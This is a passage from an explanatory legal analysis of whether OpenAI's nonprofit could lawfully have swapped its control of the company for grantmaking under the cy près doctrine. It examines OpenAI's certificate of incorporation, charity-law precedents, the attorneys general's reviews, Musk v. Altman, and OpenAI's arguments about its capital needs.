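# Whether grants can serve OpenAI's charitable mission: the cy près test applied

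## OpenAI's nonprofit and the law on changing a charity's purpose

OpenAI is a California-based artificial intelligence developer that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The charity that controls it, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), is a Delaware corporation formed in 2015. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and make grants instead. Critics answered that the charity's purpose was to control the development of AGI, so no sum of money could replace that control.

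American law limits a charity board's power to change the charity's purpose. The main doctrine is cy près, which allows a court to redirect charitable assets to a purpose close to the original when the charity can no longer reasonably carry out the original. The name comes from the law French phrase *cy pres comme possible*, "as near as possible".

### From research charity to OpenAI Foundation

In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought that progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on large computers, and a nonprofit seemed to suit that work. According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised $137 million in cash and also received computing credits, and it had no products or commercial revenue. By 2019, its leaders estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could accept outside investment.

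The nonprofit controlled this subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law, puts the cap at 100 times their investment, with any profit above it going to the nonprofit. The investor agreements described contributions as best viewed "in the spirit of a donation". Even so, the subsidiary attracted an estimated $20 billion or more.

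On 27 December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares. Under its plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff to pursue charitable initiatives in areas such as health care, education and science.

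OpenAI dropped the central part of this plan on 5 May 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman and board chair Bret Taylor said that the nonprofit would stay in control (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to advice from civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring that followed closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a PBC whose directors the Foundation appoints and can replace. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake at closing as 26%, worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to grants and other charitable work.

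The December 2024 plan therefore never took effect. Anyone asking whether cy près would have allowed it has to rely on statutes, earlier cases and the two sides' arguments.

### Why a stated purpose binds a charity

A charity has no owners who can decide to change its purpose, as the owners of an ordinary business can. People give it money, or work for it at lower pay than they could get elsewhere, because of what its founding document commits it to do. In a court filing that Chan Loui cites, former OpenAI employees said the nonprofit had used its commitment to attract and keep leading researchers. The law enforces such commitments partly to encourage giving, since donors would hesitate if a later board could spend their money on whatever it preferred.

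In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal held that a nonprofit corporation could add free clinics for poor people to its hospital but could not abandon the hospital in favor of them. The corporation had run the hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 it leased the building for 25 years to a company of hospital entrepreneurs, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million, and planned to spend much of the rent on the clinics. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of charitable money. But the corporation's founding articles described a hospital, it had always operated one, and it had raised funds from the public as one.

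The December 2024 plan is similar because in both cases a charity would hand its main operation to a business and use the income to do good. Whether the comparison holds depends on how specific OpenAI's own purpose is.

### What the attorneys general and the courts do

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, and private parties, including donors, generally have no standing, so the state attorney general acts on the beneficiaries' behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general has authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI incorporated it there, and California's has authority because it operates and holds assets there.

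Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a possible conversion and before OpenAI published its plan. Her office hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A year later she issued a Statement of No Objection, on conditions that included continued nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, quotes Bonta as promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI" afterwards.

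An attorney general can negotiate, support a change, oppose it or sue to stop it. Courts normally decide whether to approve a change of purpose, and an agreement between a charity and an attorney general may still need a judge's approval. In practice the attorney general's decision matters a great deal, because often nobody else can bring the case. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation's sale of shares to a company in which its directors had an interest, the Delaware Supreme Court said that an attorney general who does not challenge such a deal effectively ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. Jennings's statement is strong evidence that OpenAI's 2025 arrangement was acceptable to the official charged with protecting the beneficiaries, but it is not a judge's finding that the arrangement passes the cy près test.

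### The cy près test

Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz set out the order of the test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It considers the proposed new purpose only if the existing one has, and the new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one.

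These four grounds appear in the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted. The Maine Revised Statutes' *Cy pres* is one enacted version. The grounds also appear in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. "Unlawful" and "impossible" have their everyday meanings. "Wasteful" usually describes a charity with far more money than its purpose can use. "Impracticable" covers a purpose that is possible but that the charity cannot reasonably carry out, and it is the hardest of the four to define.

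None of the conditions for cy près is met just because someone has found a better use for the money. *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (Brody, 2004) describes the best-known American example, the Buck Trust. In 1975 Beryl Buck left $10 million in oil shares for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the shares were worth $400 million, and the trustee asked to spend some of the income elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. The court refused because the trust could still spend all of its income effectively in Marin.

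Courts traditionally chose a substitute purpose as close as possible to the original, but the law has loosened somewhat. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* requires only a purpose that "reasonably approximates" the original, and its commentary says the substitute need not be the closest one available.

The leading Delaware example, the Court of Chancery's *In re Estate of du Pont* (1994), shows how much can depend on the proposed substitute. Eugene du Pont's will left money to support a convalescent hospital at Pelleport, his mother's former home near Wilmington. In 1992 the medical center running the hospital moved its services to a larger hospital in the city, and it asked the court to let it use some of the money there. The court could not say that staying at Pelleport had been impracticable, since the center had moved because another option "simply appeared better". That might have defeated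 the request, but du Pont's own agreements left the center free to close the hospital. Once it had done so, the specific purpose could no longer be met, and the court considered the alternative.

The court rejected the proposal. Patients in Wilmington would have received the same kind of care, but the court read du Pont's central aim as creating a living monument to his family, on family land, that served the community. Paying for rehabilitation somewhere else did not "come at all close" to that aim. A new charitable use can therefore resemble the original and still be too different if it leaves out what the donor chiefly wanted.

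Delaware has since changed its statute. The version the court applied in 1994 covered purposes that had become "impossible or impractical of fulfillment". The later text, in the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), drops impracticability and covers a purpose that has become unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or a trust that would otherwise no longer serve any charitable or noncharitable purpose. Read literally, it is narrower than the four-ground test, so Chan Loui and Horwitz, though critics of OpenAI's plan, apply the version more favorable to the plan. However, the statute governs trusts, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation.

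### Ends and means

Cy près applies when a charity wants to change its purpose. A separate doctrine, deviation, lets a court approve a change in the means of pursuing the same purpose. Deviation is easier to obtain because the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* requires only that circumstances the donor did not anticipate are hindering the charitable purpose, and that the change would further it. A charity organized as a corporation may not need court approval to replace one activity with another that serves the same purpose.

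Much of the dispute over OpenAI is about whether the nonprofit's control of the company is part of its purpose or only a means to it. If control is only a means of benefiting humanity, the nonprofit could argue that grants are another means and that its purpose has not changed. Chan Loui takes this to be the company's position. If control is part of the purpose, giving it up requires cy près.

Courts sometimes find it hard to decide whether a charity has changed its purpose. Brody contrasts the Queen of Angels decision with a 1961 Illinois case in which a Methodist corporation formed to operate "hospitals" sold its hospital in Carbondale. The court found no change of purpose because the corporation's charter did not tie it to that site and the nonprofit buyer would keep the hospital running. In both cases, the wording of the founding document mattered, and so did what would happen to the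 work afterwards.

Brody also distinguishes between kinds of investment. Limits on how a charity invests are normally administrative, so changing them would fall under the doctrine of deviation. The exception is an investment that itself advances the charitable purpose, apart from the money it earns. A controlling stake in an AI developer could be either kind of investment. If OpenAI's nonprofit held its stake for income, exchanging control for more shares would look like portfolio management. If it held the stake to govern how the company builds AGI, the exchange would give up the control that made the investment charitable.

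### Trusts and corporations

Courts developed cy près for trusts, in which a donor sets the terms and trustees follow them. Corporations are more flexible, and nonprofit statutes generally let the board amend the corporation's purposes. How far cy près applies to charitable assets held by a corporation is less settled than the critics' summary of the test might suggest.

The starting point is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963). A foundation had transferred about 55% of its assets, some $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes, and a member sued. The court held that an outright gift to a charitable corporation does not create a trust in the technical sense. The corporation must use the gift solely for its corporate purposes, and its certificate of incorporation and by-laws determine how far that duty extends. The transfer was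 lawful because the certificate gave the foundation a very broad purpose, the well-being of mankind, and directed it to spend its capital on that purpose. *Oberly* later confirmed that corporate law governs these charities, but added that those in control have "a special duty" to advance the charitable goals and no power to act in ways that clearly threaten them.

Both decisions help OpenAI insofar as they let the board choose the means. Neither involved a board that had rewritten the charity's purpose, so they do not settle whether the old purpose or the new one would govern assets the charity already held.

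A Massachusetts case comes closer to OpenAI's situation. Hahnemann Hospital, a charitable corporation, agreed to sell its hospital to a for-profit company and become a grantmaker, and its board widened its purposes to include any activity that promotes public health. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court read the state's statute as appearing to permit the amendment, but it barred the charity from spending on the broad new purpose any sale proceeds that came from earlier gifts. The charity could still use those proceeds to support other hospitals and convalescent homes, but only if its board first found that running its own hospital was unwise or impracticable.

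That ruling rested on the unusual fact that the hospital's by-laws incorporated the terms of a particular donor's trust. In a broader comment not needed for the result, the judges wrote that if a charity could redirect old gifts simply by amending its charter, the public would have no assurance that its donations would go to similar purposes. On this view, a board may change the charity's purpose for the future, but the assets the charity already holds remain committed to the old purpose. Chan Loui describes the rule for OpenAI similarly, with court approval needed only for assets already devoted to the original purpose. That would cover nearly everything of value in the nonprofit, since it already held control of the company and a claim on future profits when the board proposed the change.

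Brody warns that applying cy près too strictly to corporations might lead directors to conclude that it is legally safest to carry on as before, even as the charity declines. Brody suggests giving boards more freedom to move within a field, with closer public oversight of substantial changes of purpose. The American Law Institute has since produced a restatement devoted to charities, with Horwitz as its lead drafter, or Reporter. The institute's *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations Is Approved* (2019) lists changes to purpose among its subjects. A restatement does not bind a court unless the court adopts it, but Horwitz's role makes it harder to dismiss the criticism of OpenAI's plan as a fringe reading of charity law.

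### The order of the questions

A court reviewing the December 2024 plan would first have to decide what the nonprofit's purpose is. If grants could serve the same purpose as control, cy près would not apply, and the dispute would be about deviation or the board's ordinary discretion. If replacing control with grants would change the purpose, OpenAI would have to show that the original purpose had become impracticable, the only one of the four grounds that seriously fits its case. If it could not show this, the original purpose would stand. If it could, the court would still have to decide whether grants for health care, education and science came close enough to that purpose, or whether some other arrangement came closer. A court could apply the same steps to the October 2025 restructuring, which kept nonprofit control and added a large grants program.

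## Would replacing control with grants change the purpose?

The nonprofit's legal purpose comes from its certificate of incorporation, the Delaware document that created it, and not from OpenAI's descriptions of its mission in tax filings or in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The 2015 and 2020 versions of the certificate's purpose clause both mention funding, and neither mentions control of a company. On wording alone, OpenAI has a better argument than its critics suggest, although the same wording limits what the nonprofit can fund.

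### The certificate in 2015, 2020 and 2025

The nonprofit filed its first certificate on 8 December 2015, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), submitted to California's registry of charities, includes a copy. The specific purpose was "to provide funding" for researching, developing and distributing AI technology. The resulting technology would benefit the public, and the nonprofit would seek to make it open source "when applicable". The clause does not mention AGI, and read on its own it seems to describe a grantmaker. The by-laws also allowed the nonprofit to make grants for the purposes in the certificate. But it did its own research from the start, and it called itself a scientific research organization on the registration form.

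OpenAI filed an amended certificate on 23 April 2020, about a year after it created the for-profit subsidiary. The purpose, as Chan Loui quotes it, became ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the clause lists "conducting and/or funding" AI research as one way to do so. The certificate also allows the nonprofit to support the safe development and distribution of the technology and its benefits, along with related educational, economic and safety policy initiatives. The amendment removed the reference to open source, and the nonprofit now promised to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit. The nonprofit already controlled the subsidiary, so the board could have written that control into the clause, but it did not.

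The October 2025 restructuring kept the existing purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", and the new PBC has the same mission. The words "as of" fix the mission at closing but do not, by themselves, rule out a later amendment.

The 2015 certificate may still matter because it declares the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes stated in it. In the Hahnemann case, Massachusetts judges barred a charity from spending earlier gifts on a purpose it adopted later. On that reasoning, the 2015 purpose would still bind property the nonprofit held before April 2020, and the 2020 purpose would bind property it received afterwards. The 2015 purpose would probably also bind the nonprofit's stake in the company, because the nonprofit received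 that stake in 2019 in exchange for assets built up under the first certificate. A Delaware court might instead read the dedication as covering the purposes as amended.

The 2015 purpose is entirely to provide funding, but only for AI technology, so the choice between it and the 2020 purpose makes less difference to grants than it first appears. A general program in health care or education would fall outside both clauses, and more clearly outside the 2015 one.

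The nonprofit's annual tax return contains a separate mission statement. In OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)*, the nonprofit said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology and spread the benefits widely. OpenAI has since reworded the statement, and The Conversation's *OpenAI Has Removed 'Safely' from Its Mission, Testing AI's Societal Role* pointed out that "safely" was gone. Rewording a tax return does not amend the certificate, though the 2020 certificate uses "safely" only in the sentence about what the nonprofit may support. A court could still read safety into the main purpose, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity.

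### The argument that money cannot replace control

Chan Loui made the case against the December 2024 plan in her own article and in another with Horwitz. Law professors, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees made a similar case to the two attorneys general in an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). Their combined argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The nonprofit has a specific purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and general good works do not serve it.
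2. The nonprofit carries out that purpose by controlling a company that is trying to build AGI.
3. No amount of money would buy the nonprofit comparable influence over how AGI develops.
4. Exchanging control for money, and spending the money on grants, would therefore abandon the purpose.

The certificate supports the first premise. Chan Loui accepts that OpenAI's position would be plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but OpenAI's purpose names a particular technology and outcome. Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote in Bloomberg Law that grants for health care, education and science could do a lot of good but had little to do with that outcome.

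The critics disagree about the second premise, and their disagreement affects which law applies. Chan Loui writes that the nonprofit's primary purpose "was to control how OpenAI did its AI development work". If so, cy près applies. The letter's signatories treat control as a safeguard for the purpose, and they argue that removing control would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries. A court could agree with them without finding that the purpose had changed. Their view fits the certificate better, because the clause names an outcome and no corporate structure, but it also gives OpenAI more room to argue that other means would serve the purpose.

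The signatories cite Sam Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee as evidence that control is essential. Altman said that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission. He listed the nonprofit's full control of the for-profit, the directors' duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, the cap on profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The signatories say that the plan put all of these at risk and that OpenAI had not explained what had changed since 2023.

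The testimony is awkward for OpenAI, but a court might give it little weight. As the signatories acknowledge in a note, Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, though California courts consider such evidence more readily. Saying that a structure protects a mission also implies that the two are separate.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. The signatories concede that money can in principle buy influence over AI development, but they argue that no purchase could now match the influence the nonprofit has. In the Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The nonprofit can make the company keep that promise while it has control, but not as a minority shareholder. The signatories also noticed that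 the plan put no price on control. The nonprofit would exchange its economic interest for shares, so it already had most of the wealth OpenAI was promising it.

Critics of replacing control with grants compare it to a nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure that nuclear technology is developed safely and for humanity's benefit, selling control of the Manhattan Project to a business in 1943 so that it can pursue other charitable work. The example raises two objections, that the nonprofit loses control at a decisive time and that it spends the proceeds on something else. Spending the money on nuclear safety would answer only the second. The objection to losing control is most persuasive when one project is far ahead of the rest, but OpenAI has strong rivals. Control of OpenAI gives the nonprofit no authority over an AGI that Google or Anthropic might build, whereas grants for safety research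 could influence several developers. Control would still be very hard to replace, but it cannot by itself ensure the outcome described in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

Chan Loui and Horwitz take a more moderate position than the letter. They wrote in Bloomberg Law that, under appropriate conditions, the nonprofit could pursue approximately its current purposes without remaining the parent company. One of their conditions was that the nonprofit be compensated for losing control, which implies that control has a price.

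### What the precedents decided

Four earlier cases are relevant to the critics' argument, but none held that a charity must keep control of a business because money could not replace that control.

The letter's signatories quote a principle from the Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that charities may use contributions only for the purposes for which they received them. Three trustees of an osteopathic college had sued to stop what they considered a breach of its charitable trust. According to LexPlug's summary of *Holt*, the college's articles committed it to running an osteopathic school, and the complaint clearly distinguished osteopathic from conventional medicine. The trial court dismissed the suit before hearing evidence. The state supreme court held that minority trustees can sue the majority, and that the attorney general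 is not the only person who can enforce a charitable trust. *Holt* supports the critics' general view of charitable purposes, but it is mainly a decision about who may sue.

*Queen of Angels* is more useful to them because the court ruled on the purpose itself. The corporation's articles allowed several kinds of medical charity besides running the hospital, and the hospital was in financial difficulty, but the California Court of Appeal held that the corporation could not abandon it for clinics. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's power to make grants would not entitle it to do only that. The comparison is weaker on the wording, because Queen of Angels' articles named a hospital, while OpenAI's certificate names an outcome and lists funding research as one way to pursue it.

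The signatories also quote the rule in *Oberly v. Kirby* against actions that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the disputed share transaction in that case stand. A family foundation can usually make grants from one set of investments as well as from another. The rule would apply to OpenAI only if the critics had already shown that the nonprofit needs control to achieve its purpose, and *Oberly* does not help them show that.

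The Hershey trust case of 2002 has the closest facts. A trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, planned to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The state's attorney general objected, and an appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against the sale, largely because of the harm it might do to the surrounding community. The trust then dropped the plan. The case shows that an attorney general can block a charity from selling control, at least temporarily, even when buyers offer a high price. OpenAI's critics can draw a closer connection between the business and the charitable purpose, because OpenAI develops the technology that its nonprofit's purpose concerns, while making chocolate was never the Hershey trust's purpose.

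### OpenAI's argument that only activities would change

In its December 2024 post, OpenAI defended the plan mainly on practical grounds, saying that the nonprofit would become one of the best resourced in history and that the plan would multiply donors' gifts "manyfold". Chan Loui infers the legal argument, which is that the nonprofit would change its activities but not its purpose, because it would use its share of the company's profits to benefit humanity.

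The certificate supports this argument. Its phrase "conducting and/or funding" suggests the nonprofit may fund research without conducting any. Funding was the entire stated purpose in 2015, and for more than three years the nonprofit had no for-profit subsidiary to control. The 2020 text also covers distributing AI's benefits and related educational and economic initiatives, so grants for AI tutors in schools or AI tools in clinics could qualify. OpenAI could add that, under its Charter, it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". That suggests it does not have to build AGI itself.

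The same texts also count against the plan. The "funding" is for AI research, not health care or science in general, and the educational and economic initiatives must be related to the technology. Both the funding and the initiatives are ways of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, so the nonprofit would need a reason to think its grants would affect that outcome. The Charter also counts against the plan, because it states that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

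Another possible defense is that the company would take over the nonprofit's purpose. In *Profit or Purpose*, an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, the interviewer asked Chan Loui why losing control would matter if a PBC had the same purpose as the charity. One answer is enforcement. Not for Private Gain points out that the attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, but only shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors pursue theirs. OpenAI had also not committed to giving the PBC the charitable mission. In a later comparison of the two plans, Not for Private Gain doubted that even the nonprofit would have kept that mission.

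Whether the purpose would change therefore depends on what the grants fund as well as on control. If the nonprofit had proposed to spend its money on AI safety research and spreading AI's benefits, OpenAI would have had a fairly good argument that it was only changing its means. The dispute would have been about whether those means were adequate. The December 2024 plan did not tie its grants to AGI, and a court would probably have treated that and the loss of control together as a change of purpose.

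The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to intervene, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. OpenAI's lawyers replied in May 2025 with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), denying that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. They argued that even if such a trust covered everything the nonprofit owned, the nonprofit's main assets were its equity interests in the for-profit, which it had never diverted to private use. They added that the nonprofit had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred in 2019.

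OpenAI's lawyers wrote their letter ten days after the company announced a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control, and much of their answer relies on that decision. For example, they rejected the petitioners' request for a valuation because it assumed a change of control that was not going to happen. They also quoted former employees who had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. If the charitable assets are only equity, selling them at a fair price might divert nothing. OpenAI could have defended the December plan that way, but its lawyers did not do so there, so the letter cannot count as a defense of grants alone.

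### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, claiming among other things that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by effectively becoming a closed-source, for-profit business. OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Northern California denied the request on 15 January 2026, in an order FindLaw published as *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

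She first decided that Musk could sue even though he was a donor. She read California law as following the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which lets a person who creates a charitable trust enforce it. Musk's use of intermediaries to give the money did not change this.

The next issue was whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. OpenAI argued that they were outright gifts for its general purposes, and such gifts do not create a trust. Musk replied that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found a genuine factual dispute about whether he had attached those terms, and she left it for trial. She rejected the argument that a donor's terms must go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital to support medical research can create a trust even if the hospital already does such research.

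A victory for Musk would not necessarily have settled whether replacing control with grants would change the nonprofit's purpose. His claim depended on terms attached to particular gifts, while the certificate governs everything the nonprofit owns. A grantmaking foundation would also satisfy a duty to remain a nonprofit without controlling a company.

In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, a major investor. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a tax-law concern about charities serving private interests. OpenAI was considering an end to nonprofit control almost three years before it published the December 2024 plan, and the reason recorded in 2022 was legal risk, not that grants would serve the mission better.

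OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. The fraud claim had a three-year limit, so it would fail if he had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and to the terms Altman sent him in 2018 for the for-profit subsidiary. Musk said that he learned the full extent of the alleged fraud only in 2023. The judge left this for trial as well. The verdict in May 2026 went against Musk on the time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

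## Has the original purpose become impracticable?

If a court found that the December 2024 plan changed the nonprofit's purpose, OpenAI would have to show that the old purpose had failed on one of the four cy près grounds. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that the burden of proof falls on whoever asks for the change.

Three of the grounds are easy to rule out. Trying to ensure that AGI benefits everyone is lawful, and OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that a charity may properly pursue its mission through a for-profit company it controls. The purpose is not impossible either. Waste is not the problem, because OpenAI complains of having too little money, as Chan Loui and Horwitz point out in Bloomberg Law. That leaves impracticability, which they call "ill-defined and rarely applied".

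OpenAI never petitioned a court for cy près, so its case has to be pieced together from blog posts, court filings and its lawyers' letter, all written for other reasons.

### The case from rising costs

Computing power is one of the main costs of developing AI. According to OpenAI's lawyers, GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2025 the $10 billion OpenAI had expected to need for AGI looked small. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Elon Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. In May 2025 Altman told employees in a letter that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

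The lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had required changes to the company's structure as a condition of investing. In April 2025 OpenAI completed a $40 billion round that valued it at $300 billion. Chan Loui reports that OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion of this if it did not make its subsidiary fully for-profit by the end of the year.

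OpenAI could argue from these facts that the nonprofit cannot reasonably carry out its purpose by keeping control. On this argument, the nonprofit can influence how AGI turns out only if OpenAI is one of the leading developers. Staying among them costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will not provide that much while the nonprofit is in control.

This is a serious argument, because a developer that had to hand back half of its latest funding round might struggle to pay for chips and researchers. The argument is weakest on what investors would accept. The lawyers blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which concerns the kind of shares on offer, not who controls the company.

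In its December 2024 post, OpenAI made one complaint about control, that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose. On that view, OpenAI would gain only the freedom to favor investors at the expense of that purpose.

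### What investors turned out to require

The December 2024 plan would have ended both nonprofit control and the cap on investors' returns. The October 2025 restructuring ended only the cap, so it partly tests OpenAI's claim about capital.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
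| What investors hold | Capped share of profits | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Capped stake, plus all profits above the cap | Shares, in an amount not yet set | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |

When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, Fortune quoted Altman as saying that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar" for fundraising. He still expected a large investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. A purpose does not become impracticable merely because raising money for it is harder than it might be, so Altman's remarks come close to conceding that the original purpose is still practicable.

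*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) offers an explanation for Altman's confidence. It reports that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with an uncapped one. If so, the condition did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

OpenAI's valuation supports the same conclusion. Its October 2025 valuation of the nonprofit's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, up from $300 billion in April. The growth of the business and the end of the cap may explain much of the increase, but nonprofit control evidently did not drive investors away. In September 2026 OpenAI also ruled out going public that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). That would have been difficult for a company that needed more capital to survive.

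Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's rival Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, although a trust with no financial stake in the company appoints four of its seven directors. The comparison is imperfect because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can remove the trust's power by changing its terms, while OpenAI's investors cannot remove the nonprofit's.

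None of this shows that the 2019 structure could have lasted. OpenAI raised money after October 2025 without the cap, so those investments don't show how much investors would have put in with the cap in place. OpenAI may well have had a good case for removing it. But the cap was a financial term, and removing it looks more like deviation than a change of purpose. Removing it also cost the nonprofit its claim to everything above the cap.

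### Whether OpenAI has to build AGI first

Even if investors had refused to fund a company under nonprofit control, critics could still have argued that the original purpose was practicable. Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that this purpose is to protect humanity, not to win a race. Not for Private Gain quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, making much the same point in 2019 when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Chan Loui also reports that AI experts who worry about existential risk think OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that it had a nonprofit structure precisely to allow this.

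The critics' best evidence is the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The text, available in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance" of success. An organization whose purpose was to build AGI itself could hardly make this promise.

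Not for Private Gain applies the same reasoning to competition with China. If OpenAI thinks an American developer must develop AGI first, it could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government.

The promise is weaker evidence than the critics suggest, though. OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, and it has promised nothing if the developer in the lead is careless. It also seems less committed to the promise than it was. In 2026 it published new principles that, according to Index.vn, do not mention stepping aside for another project. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as opposing the concentration of power in a few companies. The legal purpose has not changed, but a court might hesitate to rely on a promise that OpenAI no longer repeats.

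OpenAI replies, with support from its Charter, that it cannot shape AGI if its own models fall behind the most advanced ones. Its lawyers warned that AGI might otherwise end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission. The founders had a similar worry. Not for Private Gain reproduces a 2015 email in which Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to build it first. A charity with outdated models would also have less to offer any project it wanted to assist.

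OpenAI is probably right that its position in the industry matters, but this does not support the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the company would have stayed at the frontier while the nonprofit gave up control of it to make grants. If only those at the frontier can shape AGI, the nonprofit could no longer have shaped it. OpenAI would have to show that the company would serve the purpose just as well without the nonprofit in charge, and Not for Private Gain argues that the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the main thing that set OpenAI apart from its rivals.

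In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman give competition as another reason to keep building, saying it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This supports having several strong developers, but it does not explain why a charity should stop controlling one of them.

OpenAI can also stay near the frontier without going as fast as possible. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on Altman's call for global standards, and The National noted that he had backed a proposal for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models. If every developer slowed down, OpenAI would keep its relative position, so Altman's support for the proposal is consistent with the company's argument. But he evidently does not think slower progress would defeat the mission.

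### The Buck Trust and better uses of money

OpenAI also defended its plan by pointing to the wealth the nonprofit would have. A California court rejected a similar argument in the Buck Trust case. The trustee in that case, the San Francisco Foundation, wanted to spend money outside Marin County. It also led the 2025 petition against OpenAI. The foundation recalls in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it gave far more each year to Marin than to all the other counties combined.

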